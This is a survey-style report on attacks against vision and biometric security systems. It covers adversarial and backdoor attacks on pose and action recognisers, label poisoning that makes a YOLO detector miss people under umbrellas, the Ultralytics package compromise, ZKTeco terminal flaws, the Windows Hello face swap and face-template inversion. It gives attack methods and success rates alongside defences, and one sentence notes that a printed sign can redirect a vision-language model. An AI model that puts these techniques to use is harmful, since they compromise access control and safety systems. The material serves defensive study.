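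Careless changes would make a forearm stretch or a knee flicker. ISAAC-K, one of two attacks that Cao and colleagues designed, prevents this with two constraints. The constraint on bone length is

(1 − ε)·‖xᵢ − xₚ‖ ≤ ‖x′ᵢ − x′ₚ‖ ≤ (1 + ε)·‖xᵢ − xₚ‖

where xᵢ is a joint, xₚ is the neighbouring joint closer to the centre of the body, and the primes mark the altered positions. The researchers set ε at 0.1, so a 30-centimetre forearm must stay between 27 and 33 centimetres. The program works outwards from the centre of the body, correcting the shoulder before the elbow and the elbow before the wrist.

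The other constraint smooths the motion over time. If dₖ is the change made to the skeleton in frame k, the program replaces it with

λ·dₖ₋₁ + (1 − λ)·dₖ, where λ = exp(−10·[1 + cos(dₖ₋₁, dₖ)] / 2)

When the changes in two consecutive frames point in opposite directions, λ is 1, and the program repeats the earlier change. When the changes are at right angles, λ is about 0.007. The rule therefore removes sudden reversals, which a viewer would see as flicker, but hardly affects other changes.

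### Fooling a recogniser with a few dozen queries

ISAAC-K uses a surrogate model to find the joints that most influence the action label. It changes only those joints, then queries the target model, which returns only its top label, to find the direction and size of change that alter the label. Because the surrogate only chooses the joints, the attack depends less on the two models being similar than an ordinary transfer attack does.

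Cao and colleagues attacked ten models, using 500 motions from each of three datasets. NTU60 and NTU120 contain everyday actions, health-related actions and interactions between two people, and NW-UCLA is a smaller set with ten actions. Microsoft Kinect depth cameras recorded all three. The table shows untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success.

| Dataset and type of model | ISAAC-K success rate | Average queries per successful attack |
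|---|---|---|
| NTU60 and NTU120, six graph-based models | 97% to 100% | 17 to 43 |
| NTU60 and NTU120, two transformer models | 83% to 89% | 22 to 75 |
| NW-UCLA, four models | 91% to 100% | 23 to 50 |

Each ISAAC-K query covers a whole motion, so ISAAC-K usually needs fewer queries for a clip than Mroczek and Kepski's attack may need for a single frame. BASAR, an earlier black-box attack, generally succeeded less often and averaged up to 329 queries. Its lowest success rate was 14%, against a transformer model on NW-UCLA that ISAAC-K fooled 97% of the time.

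ISAAC-K succeeded much less often when the attacker had to produce one chosen label, with success rates of 19% to 31% on five models. Someone intercepting the data could therefore hide a fall much more reliably than fake one.

The researchers recruited 80 participants online to find out whether people would notice the changes. When asked to choose between the original label and the recogniser's wrong one for the altered motions, 92.5% chose the original label. Participants also rated naturalness from 1 to 5, and the difference between original and altered motions was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence that the two looked equally natural, because a larger study might have found a difference.

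In another test, participants saw an original motion beside its altered version and had to pick the real one. They were right 32% of the time, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the attack confuses people, but participants may have noticed a difference and found the altered version more convincing.

### A different posture below the waist

The other attack, ISAAC-N, makes large changes to parts of the body that should not affect the action label. It replaces the legs in a recorded skeleton with those of someone sitting, crouching, kneeling or half kneeling. A person drinking water is still drinking whether they stand, sit or kneel, so a good recogniser should give the same label each time.

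This replacement alone fooled six models between 5% and 37% of the time on NTU120, averaging about 21%. It required no queries and no knowledge of the model. When the attacker could also query the model and make small changes to the legs, the success rate rose to between 34% and 94%, and with small changes to the whole body it reached at least 97%.

Most actions in NTU120 mainly involve the upper body, but replacing the legs in a motion such as a kick could also change the correct label, so some successful attacks may not be real errors. Even so, the results suggest that models learn the usual posture for an action along with the action, which would also cause mistakes when nobody is attacking. A fall alarm trained mostly on people falling from a standing position might fail to recognise someone sliding out of a wheelchair.

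### Searching among natural motions

In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on individual recordings leave a slight tremor, which becomes easier to see as motion capture improves. Their attack uses a diffusion model, trained on many labelled motions, to keep the altered motion close to how people naturally move.

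At each step, the program adds noise to the original motion and to the altered one. The diffusion model then partly removes the noise, using the true label for the original and a randomly chosen wrong label for the altered one. The difference between the two results determines the next change. The program repeats this until the recogniser's output changes, so it needs the recogniser only to decide when to stop.

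The researchers tested four recognisers on 100STYLE, which contains high-quality recordings in 100 movement styles, and on HDM05, which contains 65 actions. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on 100STYLE and 99.8% on HDM05. The best older method averaged 79% and 90%. In a stricter test on 100STYLE, the program altered the motion without querying the recogniser, and 97.5% of its attacks still worked. Older attacks transferred from other models succeeded 42% to 65% of the time on average.

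To judge naturalness without comparing a motion with its original, Chang and colleagues proposed

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (d⁴J(t)/dt⁴) dt

where J(t) is a joint's position and T is the length of the motion. The fourth derivative is large when acceleration fluctuates rapidly, as it does in a trembling limb. As printed, the formula lets positive and negative values cancel, so the researchers presumably used their magnitudes. On 100STYLE, the new attack scored 16, compared with 111 for SMART, an older attack designed for skeletons, and 169 for a standard gradient attack. Lower scores mean smoother motion. Volunteers who looked for altered motions also picked out those from the new attack least often.

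The advantage almost disappeared on NTU60, where the scores were 396 for the new attack, 404 for SMART and 399 for the gradient attack. The gradient attack did better than the new one on another measure, which compares the distribution of accelerations with that of unaltered motions. Kinect recordings already contain so much jitter that added noise is hard to detect. An attacker targeting a system with a cheap depth camera may therefore gain little from the more sophisticated method.

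It is also less clear that the recogniser was wrong every time the attack succeeded. The attack moves a motion towards natural examples of another label, so the motion could start to look like those examples to a person as well. The volunteers looked for signs of tampering in batches of motions that shared a label. They might have noticed an obvious change of style, but Cao and colleagues made a more direct check by asking people to label the altered motions.

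### Attacks carried out in front of a camera

No published study has tested any of the attacks described so far with a person in front of a camera. Mroczek and Kepski altered video files and left physical tests for future work. Their attacker needs access to the frames as they pass from the camera to the model, much like a fraudster who injects a deepfake selfie. ISAAC-K and the attack by Chang and colleagues require access to the skeleton data.

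ISAAC-N is the most plausible attack for someone without such access, because a person could kneel or crouch while doing something else. Cao and colleagues suggest this but tested it only by splicing skeletons from datasets. A real person who kneels also moves their back and arms differently, and the pose estimator may lose joints hidden behind furniture.

Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, changed the scene itself by making the light flicker in a pattern that misleads a video recogniser. Their attack shifts the colour of each frame uniformly, so altering a 90-frame clip takes only 270 numbers, and a coloured LED bulb can reproduce the pattern in a room. They designed it with white-box access. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* gives a success rate of 93% for the bulb, but Pony and colleagues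 report that figure for digitally altered videos. An attack with a real bulb must work whichever frame it starts at. A version that met this requirement reached 83.1%, also in digital tests.

A printed pattern can also interfere with action recognition. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attached one to everyday objects and filmed people handling them. They had white-box access to the model, V-JEPA2-L. The pattern changed 28.2% of the model's correct action labels and 32.1% of its correct predictions of the person's next action. In digital tests, a plain black patch changed only 3% to 6% of the answers on new videos, so the design of the pattern accounted for most of the effect.

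These rates are too low to hide a long event reliably. If a system checked three clips of the same action and the pattern fooled it 28.2% of the time, all three checks would fail about 2% of the time, or somewhat more often if errors in one scene are correlated. The tests used a pattern on an object in the person's hands and did not include falls.

Only one of these teams had people carry out the attack with their own bodies. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, planted a backdoor triggered by a movement. In their illustration, someone who mimes shooting a gun while bending sideways gets the label "salute". The researchers recorded real people with a Kinect camera and tested models trained with 2% of the data altered. Bending sideways triggered the backdoor 86% to 95% of the time, crossing the hands 82% to 93%,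 and nodding, a much smaller movement, 50% to 80%. The main text does not give the number of participants.

These high rates depend on the attacker having slipped examples into the training data. The attacker then needs no access to the finished system and does not have to place each joint precisely, because the training examples varied the speed and size of the movement. When the researchers altered only 1% of the data, success rates ranged from 25% to 83%.

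The physical evidence is much stronger for object detectors. Researchers have tested altered signs on commercial cars and filmed people wearing several kinds of adversarial clothing. Wang and colleagues' AdvTiles camouflage, for example, averaged 86.2% across several detectors before they made it into clothes. None of the teams studying poses and actions tested a commercial fall alarm, driver monitor or security system.

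Clothing that hides people from the detector might be the most practical physical attack on a top-down pose estimator, which produces skeletons only for people the detector finds. Clothes printed by Zhou and colleagues suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. If a detector still found the wearer in some frames, a fall alarm could get enough skeletons to recognize the fall, or it could lack skeletons for the few frames that show it. The clothing studies measured only detection, so they don't show which is more likely.

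### Defences for pose and action systems

Mroczek and Kepski tested no defences for pose estimators. Cao and colleagues tested several for skeleton recognisers, including BEAT, a form of adversarial training that uses many probable versions of a classifier instead of one. The ISAAC-K attack still succeeded against it 97% to 100% of the time. BEAT had worked better against BASAR, an earlier attack that makes different kinds of changes.

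Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the model's answers, stopped at most 7% of ISAAC-K's attacks. Its mathematical guarantee applies only up to a certain total change across all joints. ISAAC-K instead limits the largest change to any one coordinate, so many small changes can add up to more than the guarantee covers.

Tests by Chang and colleagues show that randomised smoothing can appear stronger than it is. All their recognisers used it, and SMART fooled one of them only 42.7% of the time. When the researchers changed SMART to average over the random noise, using expectation over transformation, its success rate rose to 81.0%. The defence had mostly disrupted the attack's search for a good direction, and an attacker who knows about the noise can correct for that.

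Cao and colleagues also trained a recogniser called ST-GCN++ on examples based on their own attacks. The table shows the results when they attacked it again.

| Attack used in training and testing | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| ISAAC-K | 98% | 90% |
| ISAAC-N, legs replaced only | 18% | 12% |
| ISAAC-N, with small changes to the legs | 76% | 65% |
| ISAAC-N, with small changes to the whole body | 98% | 86% |

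The training helped a little in every case, but the stronger attacks still usually worked. The researchers suggest that their training examples were too weak because the program took only five steps to create each. More steps would make training slower. The comparison does not show how much accuracy the retrained models lost on unaltered motions.

Defences against the movement-triggered backdoor did no better. Zheng and colleagues tried removing suspicious parts of the network and retraining it after separating suspect examples from clean ones. With 2% of the training data altered, the attack on one model succeeded 99.2% of the time before these defences and at least 99.0% of the time afterwards. A filter that detects unusually consistent predictions also failed to separate triggered motions from ordinary ones.

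Conventional security protects skeletons sent to a cloud server better than any of these models does. If the device signed each skeleton sequence, as a bank's app can sign a selfie, an attacker on the network couldn't change a joint without detection. Signing wouldn't stop attacks that use a flickering lamp, a printed pattern or a person who bends sideways.

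## A compromised object-detection package and models with hidden triggers

Companies that build fall alarms or traffic cameras seldom write their own object detectors. They download a trained model and the software that runs it, so an attacker who tampers with either can reach many users at once. In December 2024, an attacker added malware to the official Python package of Ultralytics, a Maryland company that develops the widely used YOLO detectors. The package had about 60 million downloads, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Most of the malware mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The attacker did not try to fool the detector, and the malware would have worked just as well in a popular package unrelated to computer vision.

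### How the miner got into the package

Ultralytics keeps its source code on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. GitHub also runs automated programs, called workflows, for the projects it hosts. One Ultralytics workflow formatted proposed changes, and another built each new release and uploaded it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which users install it.

Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) traces the break-in to the formatting workflow. Outsiders could trigger it, but it ran with the project's permissions and copied the name of the outsider's branch (their version of the code) directly into a command. On 4 December, the attacker opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and the workflow ran them. The commands stole credentials and altered files in the build cache, a store of downloaded files that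 workflows reuse to save time. The publishing workflow used the same cache when it built the next release, just over an hour after the first pull request.

The malicious code never appeared in the public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. Ultralytics had known about the flaw since 14 August 2024, when the security researcher Adnan Khan reported it. The company fixed it the same day but reintroduced it ten days later.

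| Release | Available on PyPI in December 2024 (UTC) | Route into the package | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4th, 20:51 to 5th, 09:15 | Altered build cache | Mined when the user created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | 5th, 12:47 to 13:47 | Altered build cache | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7th, 01:41 to 10:08 | Old access token | Sent data about the computer to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7th, 02:27 to 10:09 | Old access token | Mined on Linux as soon as a program loaded the package |

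Ultralytics released 8.3.42 to fix 8.3.41, but the new version contained the same malicious code. Version 8.3.43, released later that day, was clean. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker published the last two malicious releases directly, using a PyPI access token that Ultralytics had not revoked. At least one malicious release was available for almost 22 hours in total. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), also lists the clean releases 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, so scanners that rely on it will wrongly flag them.

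In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) examined the code and found that release 8.3.45 sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens. It did not carry a miner, although some accounts say that all four releases did. The first data arrived 51 seconds after the release appeared. The attacker used a free collection service that stored only 100 requests, and Linux machines reached that limit in another 43 seconds.

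Each infected run sent two requests, so the Linux data came from about 50 runs. The counts suggest that 44 of these were GitHub workflows. Other projects were apparently installing the newest release automatically while building or testing their own software. Credentials stolen from those projects could have let the attacker into them, which would have been much more serious than the mining.

### How users noticed and what changed

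The miner was easy to notice because it used so much computing power, whereas malware that only stole credentials would not have slowed anyone's computer down. Google Colab, a service for running Python programs on Google's computers, began blocking accounts for mining, and about three hours after 8.3.41 appeared, a user complained. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reported that another user found the added code by comparing the PyPI package with the source code on GitHub. The release remained available for nearly four more hours.

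Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, said a sophisticated attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the signing system, rejected the claims that the attack was sophisticated and that it bypassed signing. The system produces attestations, signed records of which workflow built a package and from which version of the source code. The first two malicious releases had valid attestations because the genuine workflow had built them, using contaminated files.

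The attestations still helped investigators by showing that the first two releases had come through the normal workflow, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build process. The last two had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen token. PyPI expects installation tools to eventually check for missing attestations. Such a check would have exposed the last two releases but not the first two.

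According to Ultralytics' *New Release*, in version 8.3.48 the company split publishing into separate stages, so that fewer steps have permission to publish, and stopped using cached files in the process. PyPI's staff began work on finding access tokens that projects no longer use.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching code so that, by default, it no longer fetches an outsider's proposed code into a workflow that runs with the project's permissions. This probably would not have stopped the Ultralytics attack, because the vulnerable workflow fetched code with its own command instead of the tool, and GitHub says the change does not cover such commands.

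### Model files that run code

During the incident, some users also worried about Ultralytics' model files because scanners had flagged several as malicious. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms and that the attacker had edited only ordinary Python code. The worry was still reasonable because some model files can run code. Python's pickle format, which many PyTorch models use, stores an object's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Opening a malicious file can therefore run the attacker's program before the model processes any images.

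Trail of Bits found this weakness in YOLOv7, a detector with a different codebase from Ultralytics' package. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh et al., 2023) reported that the software stored and loaded models as pickle files throughout, so an untrusted model could run any code its creator chose. A malicious configuration file could do the same. The reviewers listed 12 problems, five of high severity, and judged the software unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles. They did not report that anyone had exploited these flaws.

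PyTorch, the library that runs many vision models, has a restricted loading mode meant to accept only a model's weights. Before version 2.10.0, a specially made file could corrupt memory even in this mode and potentially run code, according to *CVE-2026-24747* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Palo Alto Networks found that several other libraries, including the code for the image model FlexTok, executed code hidden in a model's metadata, the descriptive settings stored with it. The company had seen no malicious use of this flaw by December 2025. Keeping the loading software up to date fixes these flaws. Opening an unfamiliar model on an isolated computer with no stored passwords also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

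### How training plants a backdoor

A malicious model file attacks the computer that opens it, while a backdoor changes the model's answers. The movement that made an action recogniser report a salute was a trigger of this kind. To plant one, the attacker typically adds poisoned examples to the training data, each containing the trigger and a false label. Training then solves

minimise over θ [ Σ L(θ, x, y) over clean examples + Σ L(θ, T(x), y*) over poisoned examples ]

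where T(x) is an image with the trigger added and y* is the label the attacker wants. The two sums hardly conflict. The trigger is absent from nearly all clean images, so the model can learn to respond to it without getting worse at anything else. A small number of poisoned examples can be enough because the trigger predicts the false label every time it appears.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs the attack success rate, measured on triggered images, with clean accuracy, measured on ordinary images. It also defines the poisoning rate as the share of training examples the attacker poisoned. BadNets, the best-known early attack, stamped a small patch on a few training images and changed their labels. According to Abbasi and colleagues, it achieved an almost perfect attack success rate with essentially no loss of clean accuracy.

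An adversarial patch exploits a weakness that the model already has, so the attacker must search for a pattern that works. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and the model learns to respond to it, so the trigger can be an ordinary hat or pair of glasses. The attacker needs some access to the training process, which a company may provide by hiring outsiders to label its images or by starting from somebody else's trained model. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a backdoor in a general-purpose image model survives after other developers adapt the model to their own tasks. Other attacks edit a finished model's weights directly, in one case by flipping a single bit.

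The false labels determine what the backdoor does. If the attacker deletes the boxes around people who carry the trigger, an object detector learns to miss such people. If the attacker adds boxes where there is nothing, the detector learns to report objects that aren't there, and if the attacker changes the class of a box, it learns to misclassify the object. In a face recogniser, the attacker can put one enrolled person's name on photos of many people wearing the trigger, so that anyone wearing it can pass as that person.

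### A detector that misses people under umbrellas

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a backdoor triggered by the relative position of two objects, a person and an umbrella held overhead, rather than by a pattern. The umbrella's bounding box has to extend past the person's on both sides and cover the top of the person's head, but the colours and the individuals don't matter.

The attacker in this study can change labels but cannot edit images, add new ones or control the training, like a dishonest employee at a labelling company. The researchers searched the 118,287 training images of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and found 1,779 that contained the trigger, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. In one version, they relabelled the people under umbrellas as stop signs, and in another they deleted those people's boxes. They then trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the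 altered labels, starting from Ultralytics' official models.

For the physical test, they used a phone to film people with umbrellas, indoors and outdoors, at distances of 1 to 17 metres. Six videos showed the umbrella held steadily overhead. In three others, its position varied, and they deliberately included some frames that did not meet the trigger conditions. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on ordinary test images, and then the average results from the videos.

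| Measure | YOLOv3, person relabelled | YOLOv3, person hidden | YOLOv8, person relabelled | YOLOv8, person hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP without a backdoor | 68.9% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| mAP with the backdoor | 68.0% | 68.6% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| Attack success, umbrella steady | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Attack success, umbrella position varied | 98.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
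| False triggers | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

These success rates are far higher than those of most adversarial clothing. The umbrella alone does not explain these rates, because the detector rarely missed the same people when they held it in a position that did not meet the trigger conditions. Most of the mistakes came from frames close to the boundary of those conditions. But the nine videos last less than five minutes altogether, and the three with varied positions show only two people and two umbrellas.

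Because the attacker cannot add images, the trigger must already appear often in the training data. In tests on YOLOv3, attack success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, or about 1,065 images in this collection. A trigger that common will also appear often once the detector is in use. A car with this backdoor could overlook ordinary pedestrians on any rainy day, which would endanger them and make the backdoor easier to discover.

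A more detailed test might have exposed it before then. The researchers measured clean performance on 5,000 ordinary MS-COCO images, about 75 of which contain the trigger if people under umbrellas are as common there as in the training set. The failures barely affect the overall score because mAP averages over 80 types of object and most pictures of people contain no umbrella. Checking the results for people with umbrellas separately would probably have revealed the problem, but a tester would have needed a reason to do so.

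### A trigger that gives someone another person's name

Sharif and colleagues' printed spectacle frames had to suit one wearer and one target, and some pairings failed. A backdoor can remove that difficulty. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attacker adds subtle make-up to photos of James Bond in the training data and labels them as Donald Trump. The trained system still recognises Bond without make-up, but when he wears it, the system identifies him as Trump and lets him in.

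This works directly when the model learns the names of enrolled people during training. In a system that compares embeddings, people enrol after training, so the attacker may not yet know the victim's name. A backdoor could instead give every face with the trigger nearly the same embedding. If an accomplice then enrolled while wearing the trigger, anyone else wearing it would match the accomplice's template.

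Wahida and colleagues propose a defence called TrueBiometric, in which five vision-language models check each image for a trigger. If at least three detect one, the program makes small changes to the image until the face recogniser no longer returns the victim's name. It finds these changes with projected gradient descent, which attackers also use to create adversarial examples. The same process screens the training data and the faces presented later. If the models flag a genuine user by mistake, that user can still get in because the program corrects the image instead of rejecting it.

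On three standard datasets, TrueBiometric detected and corrected 100% of the poisoned images without reducing accuracy on clean ones. Some of this success comes from using a majority vote of five models. If each model independently missed one trigger in ten, at least three would miss the same trigger only 0.9% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice because models trained on similar pictures will miss some of the same triggers. The 100% result also applies only to the triggers tested. An attacker who knew which models were voting could look for a trigger that all five misclassify as everyday make-up or glasses.

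### Why testing often misses a backdoor

Many detection methods look for signs that one feature has too much influence on the model's output. Detector Cleanse, for example, pastes pieces of other objects over each detected box and measures how much the class scores vary. With an ordinary patch trigger, the scores change unusually little because the patch dominates them. Zhao and colleagues tried Detector Cleanse on 30 images containing their umbrella trigger. It flagged five (16.7%) when the backdoor relabelled the person and one (3.3%) when it hid the person. They suggest that the pasted pieces disrupt the relationship between person and umbrella, so the backdoor doesn't activate during the test.

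Maps of the image areas that most influenced the detector showed nothing suspicious either. Another defence, DJANGO, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that changes the model's output. Zhao and colleagues argue that DJANGO must fail because their trigger has no fixed pattern. This is plausible, but they give no measured result to support it.

Older defences work better against simpler attacks. According to Abbasi and colleagues, filters that search the training data for unusual examples work against many attacks that combine a repeated patch with false labels. They are less effective when the trigger differs from image to image, and they cannot help if the weights were altered after training. Removing a backdoor is also difficult. Pruning and retraining left the movement-triggered backdoor in a skeleton recogniser almost as effective as before. Wahida and colleagues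 note that such repairs often reduce accuracy on clean images, especially when the dataset is small.

Testing a finished model means guessing what might trigger a backdoor, and the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited. Checking where the model came from avoids this guesswork. If the developer publishes a signed fingerprint of the model file, a buyer can verify that nobody has changed the weights since then, without knowing what a malicious change would do. But the signature doesn't prove that the training data was clean. A developer who unknowingly trained on a contractor's poisoned labels would still sign the backdoored model, just as Ultralytics' workflow produced valid attestations for packages that contained a cryptocurrency miner.

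The developer therefore also needs to check the labels, and even a small audit can be effective. If a second, independent team relabels 200 randomly chosen images and the poisoning rate is 1.5%, the chance that the sample contains at least one false label is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 0.9% it is still 84%. A person labelled as a stop sign should prompt an investigation, but a missing box could easily pass for an ordinary oversight. The auditors would have to notice that the people without boxes were all standing under umbrellas, which would take a larger sample.

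No one appears to have publicly reported finding a planted backdoor in a vision product in use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a buyer who ran the standard benchmark on the umbrella models would have seen the score drop by less than one percentage point. The miner in Ultralytics' package, by contrast, set off an abuse alarm at Google within hours.

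## Face-scanning door terminals and stored face templates

A face-scanning door terminal is a small computer that compares faces seen by its camera with those of enrolled people and controls a lock. Someone who breaks into the computer does not need to fool the face matcher. In June 2024, the security company Kaspersky (2024) reported 24 flaws in a terminal made by the Chinese manufacturer ZKTeco, all of them ordinary software errors. Organisations use these terminals in offices, hospitals, and nuclear and chemical plants, and one device can store thousands of face templates.

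### Twenty-four flaws in one terminal

The terminal accepts a face, a password, an electronic pass or a QR code. *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, the full analysis on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the team opened a new unit, copied the software from its memory chip and searched it for errors. The table combines the team's error count with severity scores (0 to 10) from BeyondMachines' *Kaspersky reports multiple flaws including critical inZKTeco biometric access control terminal*.

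| Class of flaw | Number | What an attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) | 6 | Pass as another user or read the database | 4.6 through the QR reader, otherwise 7.5 |
| Buffer overflow (sending more data than the memory set aside for it can hold) | 7 | Run new code on the terminal | 10 |
| Command injection | 5 | Run operating system commands | 10 |
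| Unrestricted file writing | 4 | Add users or replace programs | 10 |
| Unrestricted file reading | 2 | Copy any file, including biometric data | 7.5 |

When someone shows the terminal a QR code, the software inserts the code's text into a database query to look up the user. It doesn't check whether the text contains database commands, so a specially written code can change the query. In Kaspersky's test, the terminal accepted such a code as a valid user's. The company says the terminal then treats the visitor as the last person it let in. A printed sign can redirect a vision-language model in a similar way if the model treats the sign's text as instructions. Programmers can reliably prevent the database attack, though, by sending the query and the text to the database separately.

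The terminal reads at most 20 bytes from a QR code, too few for a query that would extract other people's data. This limit, and the attacker's need to stand at the door, probably explain the low severity score of 4.6. An owner who fixed the flaws in order of severity would therefore fix this one last, even though it lets a stranger in with a printed QR code.

Exploiting the more severe flaws requires a network connection to the terminal. Its remote management service accepts only numeric passwords of up to six digits and has no password by default. An eavesdropper can work out the password from recorded traffic. All the terminal's programs run with the highest privileges, so any flaw that lets an intruder run commands gives them control of the whole device.

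With that control, an intruder can add their own photo to the list of users and walk in. They can also download an employee's photo, print it and hold it up to the camera, but this presentation attack works only if the terminal's warmth detection is off. The intruder could also use stolen photos and password hashes elsewhere. Kaminsky (2024), in *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices*, adds that a terminal is a good base for exploring a company's network because it runs no security software that would detect the intruder.

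Kaspersky examined one model running one software version and reported no case of criminals using the flaws. NVD's *CVE-2023-3939* lists the ZKTeco ProFace X and two models sold under the Smartec brand as affected, "and possibly others".

### What ZKTeco has patched

Kaspersky did not know whether patches existed when it published its findings on 11 June 2024. Three days later, ZKTeco's *System Update Notification* (2024) announced new firmware for "minor vulnerabilities" in some of its standalone terminals, available from 23 June, with updates for other models to follow within 30 working days. The timing suggests that the update fixes the flaws Kaspersky found, but the notice does not mention Kaspersky or the flaws' reference numbers. It also calls the vulnerabilities minor, although three groups of the flaws Kaspersky found had the maximum severity score.

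Owners have to download the firmware and install it on each terminal from a USB drive, so many terminals may never have received it. Someone who bought the device under another brand might not know that the notice applies to them. A newer flaw affects a separate product, ZKBio CVSecurity. In July 2026, ZKTeco (2026) warned that an attacker could download arbitrary files from systems running version 6.7.2 or earlier, and told customers to upgrade.

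Kaspersky advises owners to put terminals on a separate part of the network, replace the default passwords, turn on temperature detection and use QR codes as little as possible. Isolating a terminal would block most routes to the severe flaws, even without the update. It would not stop attacks through the QR reader, so an owner who can't update the terminal should switch the reader off.

### Exchanging faces on a Windows computer

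Office computers can also have this problem. Windows Hello for Business lets employees log in to company systems with their face. In July 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security company ERNW showed that someone with administrator rights on a computer could make one person's face open another person's account. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), on ERNW's blog, describes the attack.

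A Windows computer stores a record for each enrolled user, containing an encrypted face template and an identifier for the account it belongs to. A checksum protects the records against changes. But the information needed to decrypt the checksum is on the same computer, so an administrator can swap their own identifier with another user's and then correct the checksum. Windows still matches the administrator's face correctly, but then unlocks the other user's login key.

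An administrator already controls the computer, but the attack can also give them a colleague's access to company servers. At the Black Hat security conference that August, according to TechSpot, the researchers planted a template they had made on a different laptop, so they no longer needed the victim's own template.

A security chip called a TPM would not solve this by itself. Windows has to open the template database before it can identify the user, so the chip would have to release the key without first receiving a secret, and an administrator could request the key too. With a PIN, the user supplies a secret that the computer does not already hold. The researchers see deriving the secret from the user's face as the only complete solution, but that would require a major redesign.

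Microsoft's answer is to isolate the face matcher from the rest of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains that the camera writes images directly into protected memory, where a separate environment creates and matches the templates. Only this environment can use the keys that encrypt them, so even an administrator cannot read or replace a template by ordinary means. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reported that this blocks the attack, but not every PC supports it. According to *Cybersecurity & Protection*, from the IT company Fame Systems, the German federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), which funded the research, recommends turning the feature on but found very few sensors that fully support it.

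BSI published ERNW's full 170-page analysis in July 2026. The tests, on a 2021 business edition of Windows 10, also found weaknesses that could be exploited without administrator rights after enrolment. According to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026), the researchers enrolled a face mask and logged in with it, and when a user enrolled wearing a scarf and glasses, Windows later accepted somebody else. A careful check at enrolment would prevent both problems.

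The analysis concluded that a long PIN can be safer than face recognition on computers without the isolated mode, according to *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* (Belfiore, 2026). In November 2026, researchers at TU Berlin got around the limit on wrong PIN attempts by inserting a chip into the computer, according to WinFuture's *TU Berlin* (2026). If such an attack allowed ten guesses a second, trying every four-digit PIN would take about 17 minutes, and trying every ten-digit PIN would take about 32 years.

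### What a stolen template is worth

A thief can use a stolen template directly only if the system accepts templates from outside. For example, if a door reader computes the template and sends it to a server over an unprotected connection, the thief can send the stolen template instead, with no face in front of the camera. The system must also use the same face recognition network that produced the stolen template, because a different network turns the same face into an unrelated list of numbers.

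The thief can avoid that restriction by turning the template back into a picture. Let E be the network that computes templates and t = E(x) the stolen template of a face x. The attacker wants a program G, called an inverter, for which

cos(E(G(t)), t) ≥ τ and, for a different network F, cos(F(G(t)), F(x)) ≥ τ_F

where τ and τ_F are the two systems' match thresholds. Under the first condition, the rebuilt face passes the system that leaked the template. The second is harder to meet but more useful to a thief, since the picture would then also pass systems that have never stored that template.

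*LBFTI* (2026), a recent method of this kind, is designed to meet both conditions without access to the network's weights. An attacker who can run public photos through the network gets a template for each one, and can use these pairs to train an inverter that reconstructs a photo from its template. The inverter then works on templates of people whose photos the attacker has never seen.

Some systems try to prevent this by deriving a secret from the face, as the Windows researchers suggested. In a fuzzy extractor, enrolment turns the embedding x into a secret r and public helper data p. The system can later reproduce r from p and a new embedding x′ if x′ is close enough to x, so it does not have to store x.

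*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) tested whether existing fuzzy extractors for faces hide the original face embedding. Its attack, PIPE, assumes that the attacker has the leaked values and can query the system. The attacker computes p and r for many public photos, uses them to approximate each photo's original embedding, and trains an inverter to turn these approximations into faces. An attack succeeds if the rebuilt picture authenticates as the original person. PIPE succeeded more than 89% of the time in most tests. The paper also proposes a new extractor, L2FE-Hash, that stopped PIPE and earlier inversion attacks.

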